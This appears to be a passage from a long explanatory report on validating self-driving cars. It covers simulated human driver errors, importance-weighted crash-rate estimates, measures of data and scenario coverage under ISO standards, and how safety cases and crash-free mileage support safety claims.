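Replaying recorded cars reproduces real human behaviour, but ordinary recordings contain hardly any crashes. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) gives the average American driver's crash rate as about 1.9 per million miles. If the nuPlan cars averaged 20 miles per hour, they covered about 26,000 miles in their 1,282 hours of driving. At the average rate, a driver would have 0.05 crashes over that distance. Even if ten other cars were in view the whole time, the expected number among them would be about half a crash.

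Models that imitate the recordings inherit this gap and add errors of their own. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) examined the two leading entries in a 2024 competition for realistic simulated traffic. These collided in 5% to 6% of scenes and left the road in 6% to 12%, although the people they imitated almost never did either. The collisions probably come from small errors that compound, as they do when an imitation policy drives the car itself, and have little to do with human causes such as phones or alcohol. They also waste time, because an engineer who finds a crash in the results has to work out whether the tested car or the simulated one failed.

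Cornelisse and colleagues therefore trained simulated drivers with the reward NOMAD uses, which favours reaching a goal and penalises collisions and leaving the road. In 10,000 scenes not used in training, 99.8% of the simulated drivers reached their goals. On average, 0.44% of the drivers in a scene collided and 0.31% left the road.

That reliability helps engineers who want to vary only the weather and keep the traffic sensible. But, as in NOMAD, the reward gives the simulated drivers no reason to make human mistakes. Cornelisse and colleagues suggest that developers could tune them to crash at a chosen rate for stress tests, but developers would still have to decide which mistakes lead to the crashes.

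### Learning from crashes

One way to add drivers' mistakes to simulated traffic is to learn them from crashes. Lu, Wang and colleagues built CRAG, a system that does this in four steps.

1. A network learns a compact description of moments of collision, from the two cars' relative position, headings and speeds.
2. The program groups these moments into front impacts, left sideswipes and right sideswipes.
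3. A separate model, trained on ordinary driving, moves the simulated cars.
4. When one of them gets into a risky position near the tested car, the program adjusts that model slightly, over and over, until its predicted path ends close to the chosen kind of collision.

The adjustments have to stay small so that the car still moves plausibly. In simulated one-way traffic, CRAG produced collisions in 7.9% to 20% of runs, depending on the type of collision targeted. A baseline that picked the most dangerous of the model's predicted paths did so in 1.7% to 4.5%.

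CRAG learned from artificial crashes, although the paper's title suggests real ones. For one-way traffic, the team combined recordings of cars that had passed the same place on German highways at different times, so that they appeared to collide. For a junction, they ran a traffic model until its cars hit something. None of these crashes resulted from a driver looking away or misjudging a gap, so the data show how two cars are positioned when they touch but omit the mistake that would have come a few seconds before a real crash.

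CRAG's results therefore show that it can efficiently cause chosen kinds of crash. But the team's realism check can't establish whether people cause crashes in the same way, because it compares the generated collisions with the artificial ones.

### Distorting what a simulated driver perceives

A drunk driver's mistakes usually come from misjudging where the lane goes or how far away the next car is. *LLM-based Human-like Traffic Simulation for Self-driving Tests* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes HDSim, which produces errors in much the same way. A competent driving model controls each background car, using a top-down image of its surroundings. A language model writes a description of the driver, then code that distorts the image. The code makes the cars ahead appear further away than they are for an aggressive driver, and makes straight lane lines appear curved for a drunk one.

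HDSim distorts the information its driving model receives, and the model then responds sensibly to that false information. Aggression lasts for the whole drive, the effects of alcohol or fatigue change periodically, and distraction occurs at random. HDSim covers several of the IIHS categories this way, and an engineer can trace a crash to the distortion that led to it.

The team tested research models in CARLA among 30 of these drivers, on ten routes, each repeated three times. With normal drivers, a model called InterFuser had a perfect driving score of 100.

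| How the 30 drivers drove | Fall in InterFuser's driving score |
|---|---|
| Aggressive | 54.5% |
| Drunk | 52.3% |
| Fatigued | 38.1% |
| Distracted | 35.4% |
| Cautious | 21.9% |
| Aggressive and drunk | 64.7% |
| Drunk and distracted | 31.3% |
| Cautious and drunk | 14.7% |
| A mixture of three types, ten drivers each | 36.9% |

The paper claims that HDSim uncovers up to 68% more failures than standard tests, but its tables contain no count of failures. The nearest figure is a 67.6% fall in the driving score of another model, AIM, when all 30 drivers were aggressive. CARLA multiplies the score for a route by 0.6 for each collision with a vehicle, so two collisions per route would cut it by 64%. The 68% therefore seems to describe points lost from the driving score. The tests are still useful because they show that the models drove much worse among erratic drivers.

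Unexpectedly, drunk drivers lowered the score less when they were also distracted, and cautious drivers lowered it less when they were also drunk. Drivers who are both cautious and drunk may drive slowly and keep well back, but with 30 drives per setting and no published margin of error, chance could also explain the results.

HDSim's realism is also uneven. Li, Wu and colleagues asked five people to label the style of recorded drivers, trained classifiers on the labels and applied them to the simulated drivers. The classifiers scored 97.8 out of 100 on aggressive drivers but only 45.0 on distracted ones. The labels were themselves guesses, because nobody knew which of the recorded drivers had really been distracted or tired. The team also matched three simulated crashes to real cases from the federal survey that IIHS used, which shows that such crashes happen but not how often.

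#### Cars that a driver can't see

Many simulated drivers react to cars that even an attentive human couldn't see, such as one hidden behind a lorry, because the simulator gives them the position of everything nearby. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Generative AI Agent to Emulate Interactive Human-driven Vehicles for Automated Driving*, corrected this by working out which vehicles block each simulated driver's view and hiding whatever is behind them. Their model also learns several styles of interaction from recordings, such as a slow, tight turn and a fast, wide one.

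A final stage of training rewards the model for matching five statistics of real encounters at an American junction. These include the time to collision when a driver starts to adjust their speed and how fast the two cars are approaching each other when the adjustment ends. The mismatch between simulated and real statistics was 40% to 87% smaller than with SMART, an existing traffic model. But the average path error was almost the same, at 0.57 metres against 0.59, so a simulated car can follow nearly the right path and still give way at the wrong moment.

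The comparison somewhat favors the new model because SMART ran with placeholders instead of its map. The evidence for removing hidden cars is stronger. In encounters with a blocked view, removing them roughly halved the mismatch in how long drivers took to adjust their speed.

However, the reward also penalises getting close to other vehicles, which discourages the dangerous encounters the model is supposed to reproduce. A blocked view explains only some perception errors. Simulating a driver who has a clear view of the other car but is looking at a phone requires something more like HDSim's distortions. Hu and colleagues have not yet tested an automated car against their simulated drivers.

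### Making rare errors common, then correcting for it

Neither CRAG nor HDSim shows how often a car would crash in real traffic. To estimate that, a tester has to know how much more often errors happen in the simulator than on the road. Each simulated event then gets a weight

w = p / q

where p is its probability in real traffic and q its probability in the simulator. The estimated crash rate is the sum of the weights of all the crashes, divided by the number of simulated events.

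Suppose a real driver runs a red light once in 100,000 crossings. A simulator makes this happen once in 10 crossings, and the car under test crashes in 20% of those cases. A million simulated crossings then contain 100,000 errors and 20,000 crashes. To correct for the inflated error rate, each crash is given a weight of 0.00001 / 0.1 = 0.0001, so the estimated real rate is 2 crashes per million crossings.

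Direct arithmetic gives the same answer, since a million real crossings contain ten such errors and the car crashes after 20% of those errors. But the tester doesn't know that rate in advance and has to measure it. Seeing 100 crashes would take about 50 million simulated crossings with errors at their real frequency, but about 5,000 with one error in ten crossings.

If drivers in a new city run red lights five times as often, the weight becomes 0.0005 and the estimate becomes 10 crashes per million crossings. The tester doesn't need to run the simulation again if the car still crashes in 20% of cases. But that percentage will change if drivers there also enter the junction faster or later in the red phase.

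#### Dense reinforcement learning

*Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) combined this weighting with simulated drivers that learn which dangerous manoeuvres to make and when. Ordinary reinforcement learning does badly at this because almost every moment of driving is uneventful, so the team removed those moments from the training data and joined the dangerous ones together. Michigan Engineering (2023) gives running a red light as an example of what they kept.

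Changing only a few moments also keeps the weights usable. A drive's weight is the product of the weights of all the decisions the simulator altered. If it altered 100 decisions and each had a weight of either 0.9 or 1.1, the drive's weight could range from about 0.00003 to 14,000, and a few drives could dominate the estimate.

Feng and colleagues report that their method makes evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times more efficient. They also tried it on test tracks, where a real car running Autoware, an open-source driving system, encountered simulated traffic through augmented reality. Liu, Yan and colleagues, from the same Michigan group, later estimated in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) that a version called Autoware.Universe would crash 0.00301 times per mile, or once every 330 miles, which is about 1,000 times the human rate. This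 estimate is weak evidence about commercial robotaxis, but a regulator could use a crash rate like this more readily than a bare count of provoked crashes.

The weak point is p, the frequency of people's dangerous errors, which is hard to measure because such errors are so rare. It also varies from place to place. The group trained an earlier traffic model, NeuralNDE, on data from one roundabout in Ann Arbor, according to Evans (2023) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety Tested on Machine-Learning Model Roadway*. Error rates from a roundabout may not apply to a junction with traffic lights in the same town, let alone to roads in Singapore. Liu and Feng warn in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that inaccurate simulated drivers can make an automated car look either safer or more dangerous than it is. If p is five times too low, the estimated crash rate will be five times too low as well,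 and running more simulations won't correct it.

### Near misses as training data

Simulated errors can train a car as well as test it. Crashes alone are poor training data because they are scarce and show only what went wrong. Near misses show how someone recovered from a dangerous situation, which is missing from recordings of careful driving. They are also more common than crashes. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) cites a large study of naturalistic driving data with hundreds of crashes and thousands of near-crashes.

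In *Dynamically Expanding Capacity of Autonomous Driving with Near-Miss Focused Training Framework*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) rewarded simulated drivers for causing near misses. They trained these drivers and the automated car together, so the encounters got harder as the car improved. This avoids wasting training on situations that the car always survives or cannot survive.

In July 2026 a University of Michigan team announced that training on both crashes and near misses had improved a vehicle's "safety performance" by 90%. The team was trying to overcome what Henry Liu, director of the university's Mcity test facility, calls the seesaw problem, in which developers train a system to fix one fault and later another side of that fault, or a new one, appears. Liu says near misses occur a thousand times more often than crashes in simulated testing, so they provide many more examples of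 what the system should do.

The 90% figure is hard to interpret because Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* gives neither the measure nor the baseline, and a photo caption gives the figure as "up to 90%". The Center for Connected and Automated Transportation's *Self-driving cars* repeats the number without adding either. It could mean 90% fewer crashes than before the extra training, 90% fewer than after training on crashes alone, or an improvement in some other score. The second would be much stronger evidence that training on near misses helps. Even a 90% cut in crashes would leave Autoware.Universe with about 100 times the human crash rate, based on the rate that Liu, Yan and colleagues estimated for it.

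Training in traffic full of errors may also make a car too cautious. If one simulated driver in ten runs the red light, it makes sense for the car to slow down at every green. Doing so on a real street would hold up traffic and might get the car hit from behind. Neither Michigan account covers how the vehicle drove in ordinary traffic after its training.

### Errors that no human would make

Simulated drivers trained to cause crashes may do things that no person would, such as swerving into the tested car for no reason or boxing it in from three sides. Lu, Wang and colleagues criticize earlier adversarial methods for this. Those methods often alter the starting positions or use hand-written goals. A developer could spend months fixing crashes that would never happen on a road.

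Weighting answers part of this objection. An error that no human makes has a probability p of zero, so it gets a weight of zero and doesn't affect the estimate. But p comes from recordings. If no recorded driver fainted at the wheel and crossed into oncoming traffic, a model of human driving may give that a probability of zero too, and the weighting will remove a real danger along with the impossible ones. Incapacitated drivers behave in ways that look adversarial, since they neither brake nor steer away.

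An implausible error can still expose a real fault. Suppose a simulated car stops suddenly on a clear road, 60 metres ahead of a tested car travelling at 15 metres per second. The tested car needs about 24 metres to stop if it reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared. If it hits the stationary car anyway, it would probably hit a broken-down one as well, so the developer should fix the fault however unlikely the sudden stop was. But if a simulated car swerves into the tested car's path 0.3 seconds before impact, nobody could have reacted in time, and the developer learns almost nothing from the crash.

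When a simulated crash involves another driver's mistake, it is more useful to know whether an attentive driver in the tested car's place could have avoided the crash than whether a human would have made the mistake. CRAG's collision rates and HDSim's driving scores don't separate avoidable crashes from unavoidable ones. In one HDSim case, a tired driver runs into the back of the tested car after it brakes abruptly. The tired driver reacts late, but the braking may also have been unnecessary.

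The objection rules out using a raw collision rate, such as CRAG's 20%, to measure how safe a car is. It matters much less when a developer uses the same traffic to look for faults and checks each crash afterwards.

Estimating a crash rate for a new city requires local counts of human error, which are slow to collect. If drivers ran one red light per 100,000 crossings, a developer would have to observe 10 million crossings to record 100 cases. A roadside camera at a junction with 20,000 crossings a day would need 500 days to do this, and would cover only one kind of error at one junction.

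## Measuring what the training and test data cover

No developer can record every kind of human error at every junction, let alone in every kind of weather. Developers measure coverage to judge what is missing. Coverage is how much of the operational design domain their data represent. *SCOUT* (2025), which describes a coverage-checking tool, defines coverage in terms of all possible conditions, behaviours and hazards in that domain. Nobody can list all of these, so every practical measure counts something narrower.

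Distance driven doesn't measure coverage, because there is no total to divide it by. A fleet that has driven a million kilometres may have driven the same 100 kilometres 10,000 times. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, follow earlier work in looking for a percentage that can realistically reach 100. The meaning of that percentage depends on what the developer counts.

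| What the measure counts | Example | What 100% can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Listed conditions | Night, rain, a two-lane road | What other road users did, and any condition not on the list |
| Scenarios | A car cuts in 15 metres ahead, travelling 5 metres per second slower | Events that fit no listed scenario, and conditions such as glare |
| Regions of the learned representation | Groups of images that a network treats as similar | Differences that the network ignores |

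The figures below come from public datasets and research models, although the standards also apply to commercial systems.

### Describing the operating conditions

ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), sets out how to describe an operational design domain. The description has three parts. Scenery covers fixed features such as roads, junctions and signs, as well as temporary structures. Environmental conditions include weather, dust, light and data connections. Dynamic elements are the traffic and the vehicle itself. Each part divides into finer levels. For example, the entry for lanes includes the direction of travel, so a developer can state whether the system is built for left-hand traffic.

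A developer who lists an attribute without qualifying it also includes everything under it, so "rainfall" includes downpours. If the system can handle only light rain, the developer has to state that limit (ISO's example is less than 2.5 millimetres an hour). Naming a district includes everything inside it, presumably including road works, except what the developer explicitly excludes.

The standard also defines a target operational domain, the real conditions in which people will expect the system to work. Data can cover the whole design domain and still leave out much of the target domain. ISO accepts that no practical description of a design domain will capture everything in the target domain, so the car also needs to respond safely when it leaves the conditions it was built for.

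Developers must compare their test scenarios with the description to analyse coverage, but the clause requiring this sets no minimum percentage. ISO's first edition, from August 2023, is still current.

### When "rain" means drizzle

Counting clips by label can overstate how well a dataset covers a condition. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 clips labelled "rain", of which 980 show drizzle and 20 show a downpour. Drizzle barely changes a camera image, whereas a downpour can blur the lens and hide the lane lines. A system trained on these clips would have few examples of the rain most likely to make it fail. The share of nuScenes frames that show rain has the same limitation, because it doesn't measure how heavy the rain was.

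Datasets rarely record the exact weather, as Kroth, Martinez and Peters (2026) found in *Towards Safer Cities*. Researchers can use weather services to look up the conditions for the time and place of a recording, but these services calculate past weather from models, so their figures may not match what the car drove through. Averages also hide extremes. If rain falls at 15 millimetres an hour for 20 minutes and the rest of the hour is dry, the hourly average is only 5 millimetres an hour.

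Finer labels would help, and software could supply some of them. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026) uses vision-language models to recognise 232 concepts, including 55 kinds of road marking and 12 weather conditions, whereas an earlier system recognised only 24 driving contexts. But the paper cites evidence from augmented reality that such models struggle with precise states and fine distinctions, so they might label a downpour as just rain.

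Counts of road features can also mislead. Kroth and colleagues searched a public map for roundabouts that trucks can use within 10 kilometres of central Darmstadt, Germany. They got 66 results for 33 roundabouts, because the map splits some roundabouts into several pieces. They counted four roundabouts in the whole nuScenes dataset and ten in TruckScenes, which was recorded from a truck in Bavaria.

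A large count can also represent very little driving. In *What Did I Learn?*, Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025) counted road situations in part of the nuPlan data, taking a snapshot every half second. They found 508 instances of the car entering, leaving or driving on a roundabout in Singapore, and 219 in Boston. The Singapore instances amount to about four minutes of driving at most, and many probably show the same few trips round the same roundabout.

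### Why testing every pair isn't enough

Even with accurate labels, testing every combination of conditions can take a long time. Ten conditions with five possible values each give 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. If each simulated test took 30 seconds, one computer would need over nine years to run them all.

Engineers often settle for pairwise coverage, which means testing every pair of values from different conditions at least once. Ten conditions with five values each form 45 pairs of conditions, and each of those has 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of values, or 1,125 in total. A single test covers 45 of them, and 50 well-chosen tests are more than enough to cover them all.

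Suppose the car fails only when low sun reflects off a wet road with faded lane markings. These three tests cover every pair of those conditions but never all three together, so they would miss the failure.

| Test | Light | Road surface | Lane markings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low sun | Wet | Clear |
| 2 | Low sun | Dry | Faded |
| 3 | Overcast | Wet | Faded |

The same ten conditions have 15,000 triples of values. One test covers 120 of them, so 50 tests cover at most 6,000 and miss at least 9,000. Engineers can leave out triples that are impossible or hardly ever occur. They can also cover every triple with several hundred tests, but a danger may appear only when four conditions combine.

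Passing one test of a combination is also weak evidence that the car can handle it. If the car fails in one out of 20 encounters with a combination, a single test will miss the fault 95% of the time.

Engineers can create any combination of conditions in a simulator, but they have to find it when recording on real roads. According to Kroth and colleagues, recording teams can plan easily for road layout, because maps show it, and to some extent for weather. Temporary changes and the behaviour of other road users are the hardest to plan for. These include the road works and human mistakes that have caused trouble for automated cars.

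### Counting scenarios

A list of conditions can show that a car drove on a wet motorway at night, but not whether anyone cut in front of it. A scenario also describes what the road users do.

ISO 34505, *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2025), explains how to evaluate scenarios and turn them into test cases with set steps and pass criteria. Developers can rate a scenario by its criticality (how dangerous it is likely to be), its complexity (how many factors can vary) and its exposure (how often it occurs). For example, following another car in a slow motorway queue has low criticality, while having a much slower car cut in just ahead on a fast city road has high criticality.

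These ratings help developers decide what to test first, but a high rating doesn't mean that the tests cover much. After running the tests, developers must compare each one with its specification, but evaluating the coverage of the whole set is only recommended. ISO's current edition is the first, from June 2025.

ISO also points out that an exact scenario has a probability of zero. Developers therefore have to count recordings within ranges, such as gaps of 10 to 15 metres, and the width of those ranges affects the result. Suppose a developer has 500 recorded cut-ins, with gaps of 5 to 50 metres and speed differences of up to 15 metres per second. Ranges of 5 metres and 5 metres per second give 27 combinations, and the recordings could easily cover all of them. Ranges of 1 metre and 1 metre per second give 675 combinations, and 500 recordings can cover at most 74% of them.

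#### More than 200,000 scenarios from six places

De Gelder and colleagues measured scenario coverage on real recordings from highD, a dataset that drones recorded above six sites on German motorways. They used ten scenario categories, such as following a car ahead that keeps a steady speed, and 18 tags for details such as a vehicle to the left. Their formula is

Coverage(n) = Σ min(n, N) / (n × number of tags × number of categories)

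where N is the number of scenarios in one category with one tag, n is the number the developer wants of each, and the sum runs over all 180 combinations. With n = 10, a combination with 40 examples counts as 10 and a combination with 5 counts as 5. Having plenty of one kind therefore can't make up for a shortage of another.

The team found more than 200,000 scenarios. Coverage was 100% with n = 10, so every combination had at least ten examples. With n = 100, only some of the tags reached 100%. The recordings therefore cover these scenarios well, but none of the 18 tags describes weather, light or road layout. The result also can't show how many separate events produced the examples, because one wave of braking in a queue can produce a scenario for every car.

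De Gelder and colleagues also checked how much of the driving their categories describe. About 75% of the recorded moments belonged to at least one scenario. In the other 25%, there was no vehicle nearby, or none was doing anything on the list. Adding a category for having no vehicle ahead would raise the figure to 100% without any new data. That category seems reasonable on a motorway, but a developer could also reach 100% by adding one called "other", which would hide everything the list had missed.

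### Regions of the learned representation

A neural network converts each image into a long list of numbers, called features, and images that the network treats as similar get similar lists. Developers can group their training images by these features and see whether images from a new city fall into groups with many training examples or few. They don't have to name the conditions in advance, so they may find differences they hadn't thought to look for. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar comparison that a car can make while driving, between live features and reference features, to detect a distribution shift.

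The method can't detect differences that the network's features don't capture. If a network that mislabels minibuses as cars also gives the two similar features, minibuses will appear to be in one of the best-covered regions. A new camera may cause the opposite error by giving every image unfamiliar features even though the driving is the same.

*Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, found a similar limit in older methods that group scenarios by features an engineer has chosen. Their coverage is only as complete as those features. Engineers don't have to choose learned features, but these are harder to interpret, so a developer who finds a nearly empty region may not know whether to record tunnels, snow or something else.

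### Hazards that nobody has listed

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), known as ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. For example, a camera can work properly while the neural network fails to recognise what the image shows. The standard applies to both driver assistance and automated driving, and divides scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous.

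| | Hazardous for this system | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Change the system or restrict its use, then test | Keep checking after software changes |
| Unknown | Search for them and estimate the remaining risk | Harmless, but nobody has confirmed this |

Coverage of a list applies only to scenarios in the top row. Developers can look for scenarios in the bottom row by running long road tests and monitoring the cars in service.

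A change to the system can also make a scenario hazardous. Waymo's school bus failures, for example, began after a software release. Earlier test results would have been falsely reassuring, however well the tests covered school buses.

The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 is still current, but ISO has been working on a draft of its replacement since July 2026.

#### Estimating how often something new turns up

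Developers can't list unknown scenarios, but they can estimate how often one will occur. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses the kinds of event that a record contains exactly once:

P(new type) ≈ n₁ / N

where n₁ is the number of types that appear once and N is the total number of encounters. If 40 types appear exactly once in 10,000 encounters, the chance that the next encounter is of a new type is about 40 / 10,000 = 0.4%, or one in 250.

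This works because we can remove each encounter from the record in turn and check whether its type appears among the other 9,999. For 40 of the 10,000 encounters it doesn't, so each of those would have been new to someone who had seen all the rest.

The estimate doesn't measure how dangerous the new types will be, and it depends on how finely the developer sorts encounters into types. It will be low if all road works count as one type, because few types will then appear only once. If every arrangement of cones is its own type, almost every encounter with road works will be new.

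Encounters also need to be independent. If the seven Waymo cars that entered closed freeway lanes on 18 May 2026 all met the same closure, counting by car would record that type of encounter seven times, so it would no longer count as a type seen once. Counting separate events rather than cars would avoid this.

#### Why the estimate fails in a new city

The estimate assumes that the next encounter comes from the same source as the earlier ones. Suppose the 10,000 encounters come from Phoenix and the company then starts driving in London, where 5% of encounters are of types that never occur in Phoenix. The true chance of meeting a new type is then at least 5%, more than 12 times the estimate.

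More driving in Phoenix would widen the gap between the estimate and the chance of meeting something new in London. If the company recorded 100,000 encounters in Phoenix and 40 types still appeared only once, the estimate would fall to 0.04%, but the chance in London would still be at least 5%. To estimate that chance, the company has to start a new count with encounters from London. The same problem can arise within one city, because the company can't tell from a summer record how often something new will happen in winter.

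### Does higher coverage predict fewer failures?

There is little direct evidence on this. Braat and colleagues trained a research planner on nuPlan recordings from Singapore and tested it on recordings from Boston. They described each scene by nine patterns, such as approaching an intersection or having a vehicle ahead, and counted how often the same combination of patterns appeared in the Singapore data. They then calculated

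Coverage = min(n, c) / n

Competence = Coverage × (1 − Complexity)

where c is the number of matching scenes and n is the number that the team considered sufficient. Complexity runs from 0 to 1 and rises with the variety of objects, the number of obstacles and how close and fast the traffic is. A scene with 600 matches out of a desired 1,000 and a complexity of 0.25 gets a competence of 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45.

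The planner made only slightly smaller errors in scenes with high competence, whereas a good measure would show a large difference. The correlations between competence and four measures of error ranged from −0.09 to −0.10. They are statistically significant, but each accounts for only about 1% of the variation in errors. The share of scenes in which the planned path ended more than two metres from the recorded one even rose between the lowest competence scores and the middle ones.

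Braat and colleagues give two likely reasons. A planner can get an unfamiliar scene right, for example by staying still behind a stationary vehicle, and the nine patterns leave out details that affect its performance, such as which side of the road traffic uses. A Boston intersection can therefore score as well covered by examples from Singapore, where traffic keeps left. The score also mixes coverage with complexity, and the errors measure distance from a recorded path rather than collisions, so the experiment tests the question only indirectly.

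In online mapping, Hubbertz and colleagues found a much stronger correlation, 0.57, between one model's errors and how unfamiliar the road shapes were. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the tasks differ and a mapping model has to draw the road shape itself. But they suggest that coverage predicts errors better when it is measured on something the task depends on. A more direct test would be to train the same policy on equal hours of driving with high and low coverage, then count each version's failures in closed-loop tests.

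### What training data and test data each have to cover

Training coverage shows which situations a policy could have learned from, and test coverage shows which situations testers have checked it in. Either can be high while the other is low.

| | In the tests | Not in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| **In the training data** | The result shows whether the policy learned it | The policy may have learned it, but nobody has checked |
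| **Not in the training data** | The result shows whether other experience was enough | The policy had no examples, and nobody has checked |

Training coverage matters because tests sample only some of the situations a car could meet, and the results don't show how it would behave in the rest. A developer who tests cut-ins at 10 and 20 metres has to assume that the car will also cope at 15. That assumption is easier to defend if the training data include many cut-ins at distances in between. But training coverage can't replace the tests, because a policy can be trained on a situation and still handle it badly, especially if the data contain only a few examples of it among millions.

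ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), sets out a life cycle for training data in which developers analyse how gaps in a dataset could cause harm, turn the results into requirements, and then design and build the dataset to meet them. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm list nine properties that the specification uses to judge datasets: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability.

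Completeness is the closest of these to coverage. A dataset with no night driving is incomplete if the system is supposed to work at night. Independence means that information doesn't leak between datasets. Leaks happen if neighbouring frames of a video go into both training and testing, or if all the data come from the same streets. Abbaspour and colleagues suggest preventing overlap by sampling at random within categories or splitting the data by date. Neither method would have prevented the same streets from appearing in both sets in NAVSIM, so developers also need a geographic split.

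Completeness can conflict with representativeness, at least when "representative" means matching how often things happen on the road. If one trip in 100,000 includes a flooded road, a representative set of 10,000 trips will probably contain no flooded roads. A developer can use two test sets, one with natural proportions to estimate how often the car fails and one full of rare situations to find out how it fails.

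Requirements that are easy to check may also have little to do with coverage. For example, Abbaspour and colleagues describe a requirement that a dataset for training and validation contain at least 10,000 images, all annotated. Ten thousand images of one street on a sunny afternoon would meet it. Verification checks whether a dataset meets its requirements, while validation checks whether those requirements suit the intended use. Only validation would reveal that these images don't cover driving at night.

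ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, which is less formal than a full international standard. The 2024 edition is current, although ISO decided in February 2026 to amend or revise it. Work on a technical report about applying the specification began in June 2026, according to *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, a project page from DIN, the German standards body.

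Developers also have to divide rare recordings between training and testing. If a developer has only ten clips of flooded roads, each clip used for training leaves one fewer for testing. Splitting the clips evenly doesn't give a reliable test if all ten show the same flood, because the policy may simply recognise the street. If the policy fails a test and the developer then trains it on that clip, the clip no longer works as a test, and the developer needs footage of another flood.

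## From coverage to a safety claim

High coverage shows that a developer has examined most of the relevant situations, but the car may still drive badly in them. To argue that it drives well enough, developers write a safety case. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes this as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a stated environment.

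UL 4600 is a standard for judging such arguments about vehicles that drive without human supervision, not a test of the vehicles themselves. "We're not standardizing the product," said Phil Koopman of Edge Case Research in Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. The standard gives criteria for assessing a safety case but doesn't prescribe what one looks like, according to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*. UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* describes the standard's long lists of topics to consider as non-exhaustive. Design teams have to add whatever their own operational design domain requires, so a developer moving to a city with trams has to consider trams even if the lists omit them.

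Suppose a developer wants to claim that its car won't hit pedestrians who step out from between parked vans in a new district. Four kinds of evidence could support that claim.

| Evidence | What it adds | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage analysis | The tests span the walking speeds, gaps and street widths found in the district | The list includes everything that matters |
| Simulation | Results for 10,000 variations, including very dangerous ones | Simulated sensors, brakes and pedestrians behave like real ones |
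| Track tests | The real car's response to a dummy in 50 of those variations | A dummy on a clear track is enough like a person on a street |
| Road miles | How people really step out, and events that nobody listed | The miles came from similar streets, with similar software |

Each kind of evidence can expose a fault in another. If the car needs a metre more to stop on the track than in the simulator, the developer has to correct the simulator and rerun the variations. If road recordings show children running out at 4 metres per second and the tests only went up to 2, coverage was lower than the developer thought.

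The last entry in the table is the hardest to defend. Nearly all of a developer's road miles come from places where it already operates, and many were driven with older software. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that testing supports a reliability claim only if the tested software version is the one the claim covers. Under that rule, a developer that updates its fleet's software every month would have to start collecting evidence again every month. Developers instead argue that the old evidence still applies, but a distribution shift can invalidate that argument even when the rest of the safety case is sound.

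### Waymo's published framework

Waymo uses twelve criteria to decide whether a release is ready. According to Waymo (2025), together they have to show strong performance suited to the use and the deployment locations, control of known risks, and monitoring that can catch new ones. Waymo applies its methods to three layers: the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour, and operations, which would include remote assistance.

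*Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) also describes a "Case Credibility Assessment", which checks whether the argument and its evidence can be trusted, and continuous monitoring, which feeds new hazards back into the process after release.

Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, and replaced each driver in turn with its own system in simulation. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about Chandler, but applying it to Boston requires a further argument about how fatal crashes there differ.

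Waymo (2025) reports that the German testing company TÜV SÜD has audited its safety case programme. An audit like this can confirm that a company follows a rigorous method. But Waymo's cars drove into the closed freeway lanes after the November 2025 audit, so a well-run process evidently didn't prevent that failure.

### What event-free miles can show

Suppose a car has driven n miles without a serious crash. Its true crash rate is probably not zero, and a short calculation shows how high it could be. If crashes are independent and happen at a rate of λ per mile, the chance of having none in n miles is

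P(none) = e^(−λn)

The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. Setting e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives λn = ln 20 ≈ 3.0, so

upper limit ≈ 3 / n

This is the rule of three. After 3 million miles without a serious crash, the upper limit is one per million miles.

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research institute RAND, used essentially this calculation to show how hard it is to prove safety by driving. Americans had suffered 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that an automated car's rate is no higher, it would have to drive

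n = 3.0 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years. Injuries are much easier, because people reported 77 of them per 100 million miles, and under 4 million injury-free miles would be enough.

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost RAND's figure. That doesn't settle the question about deaths, because RAND's minimum applies only if nobody dies and assumes one unchanging system. Waymo considers its mileage too small for a separate result on fatalities.

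### Two million miles in a new city

A hypothetical fleet has had two serious crashes in 98 million miles in familiar cities and none in its first 2 million miles in a new one. The company pools these and reports two serious crashes in 100 million miles, or 0.02 per million. The data from the new city alone support only an upper limit of 3 / 2 = 1.5 per million, 75 times the reported rate.

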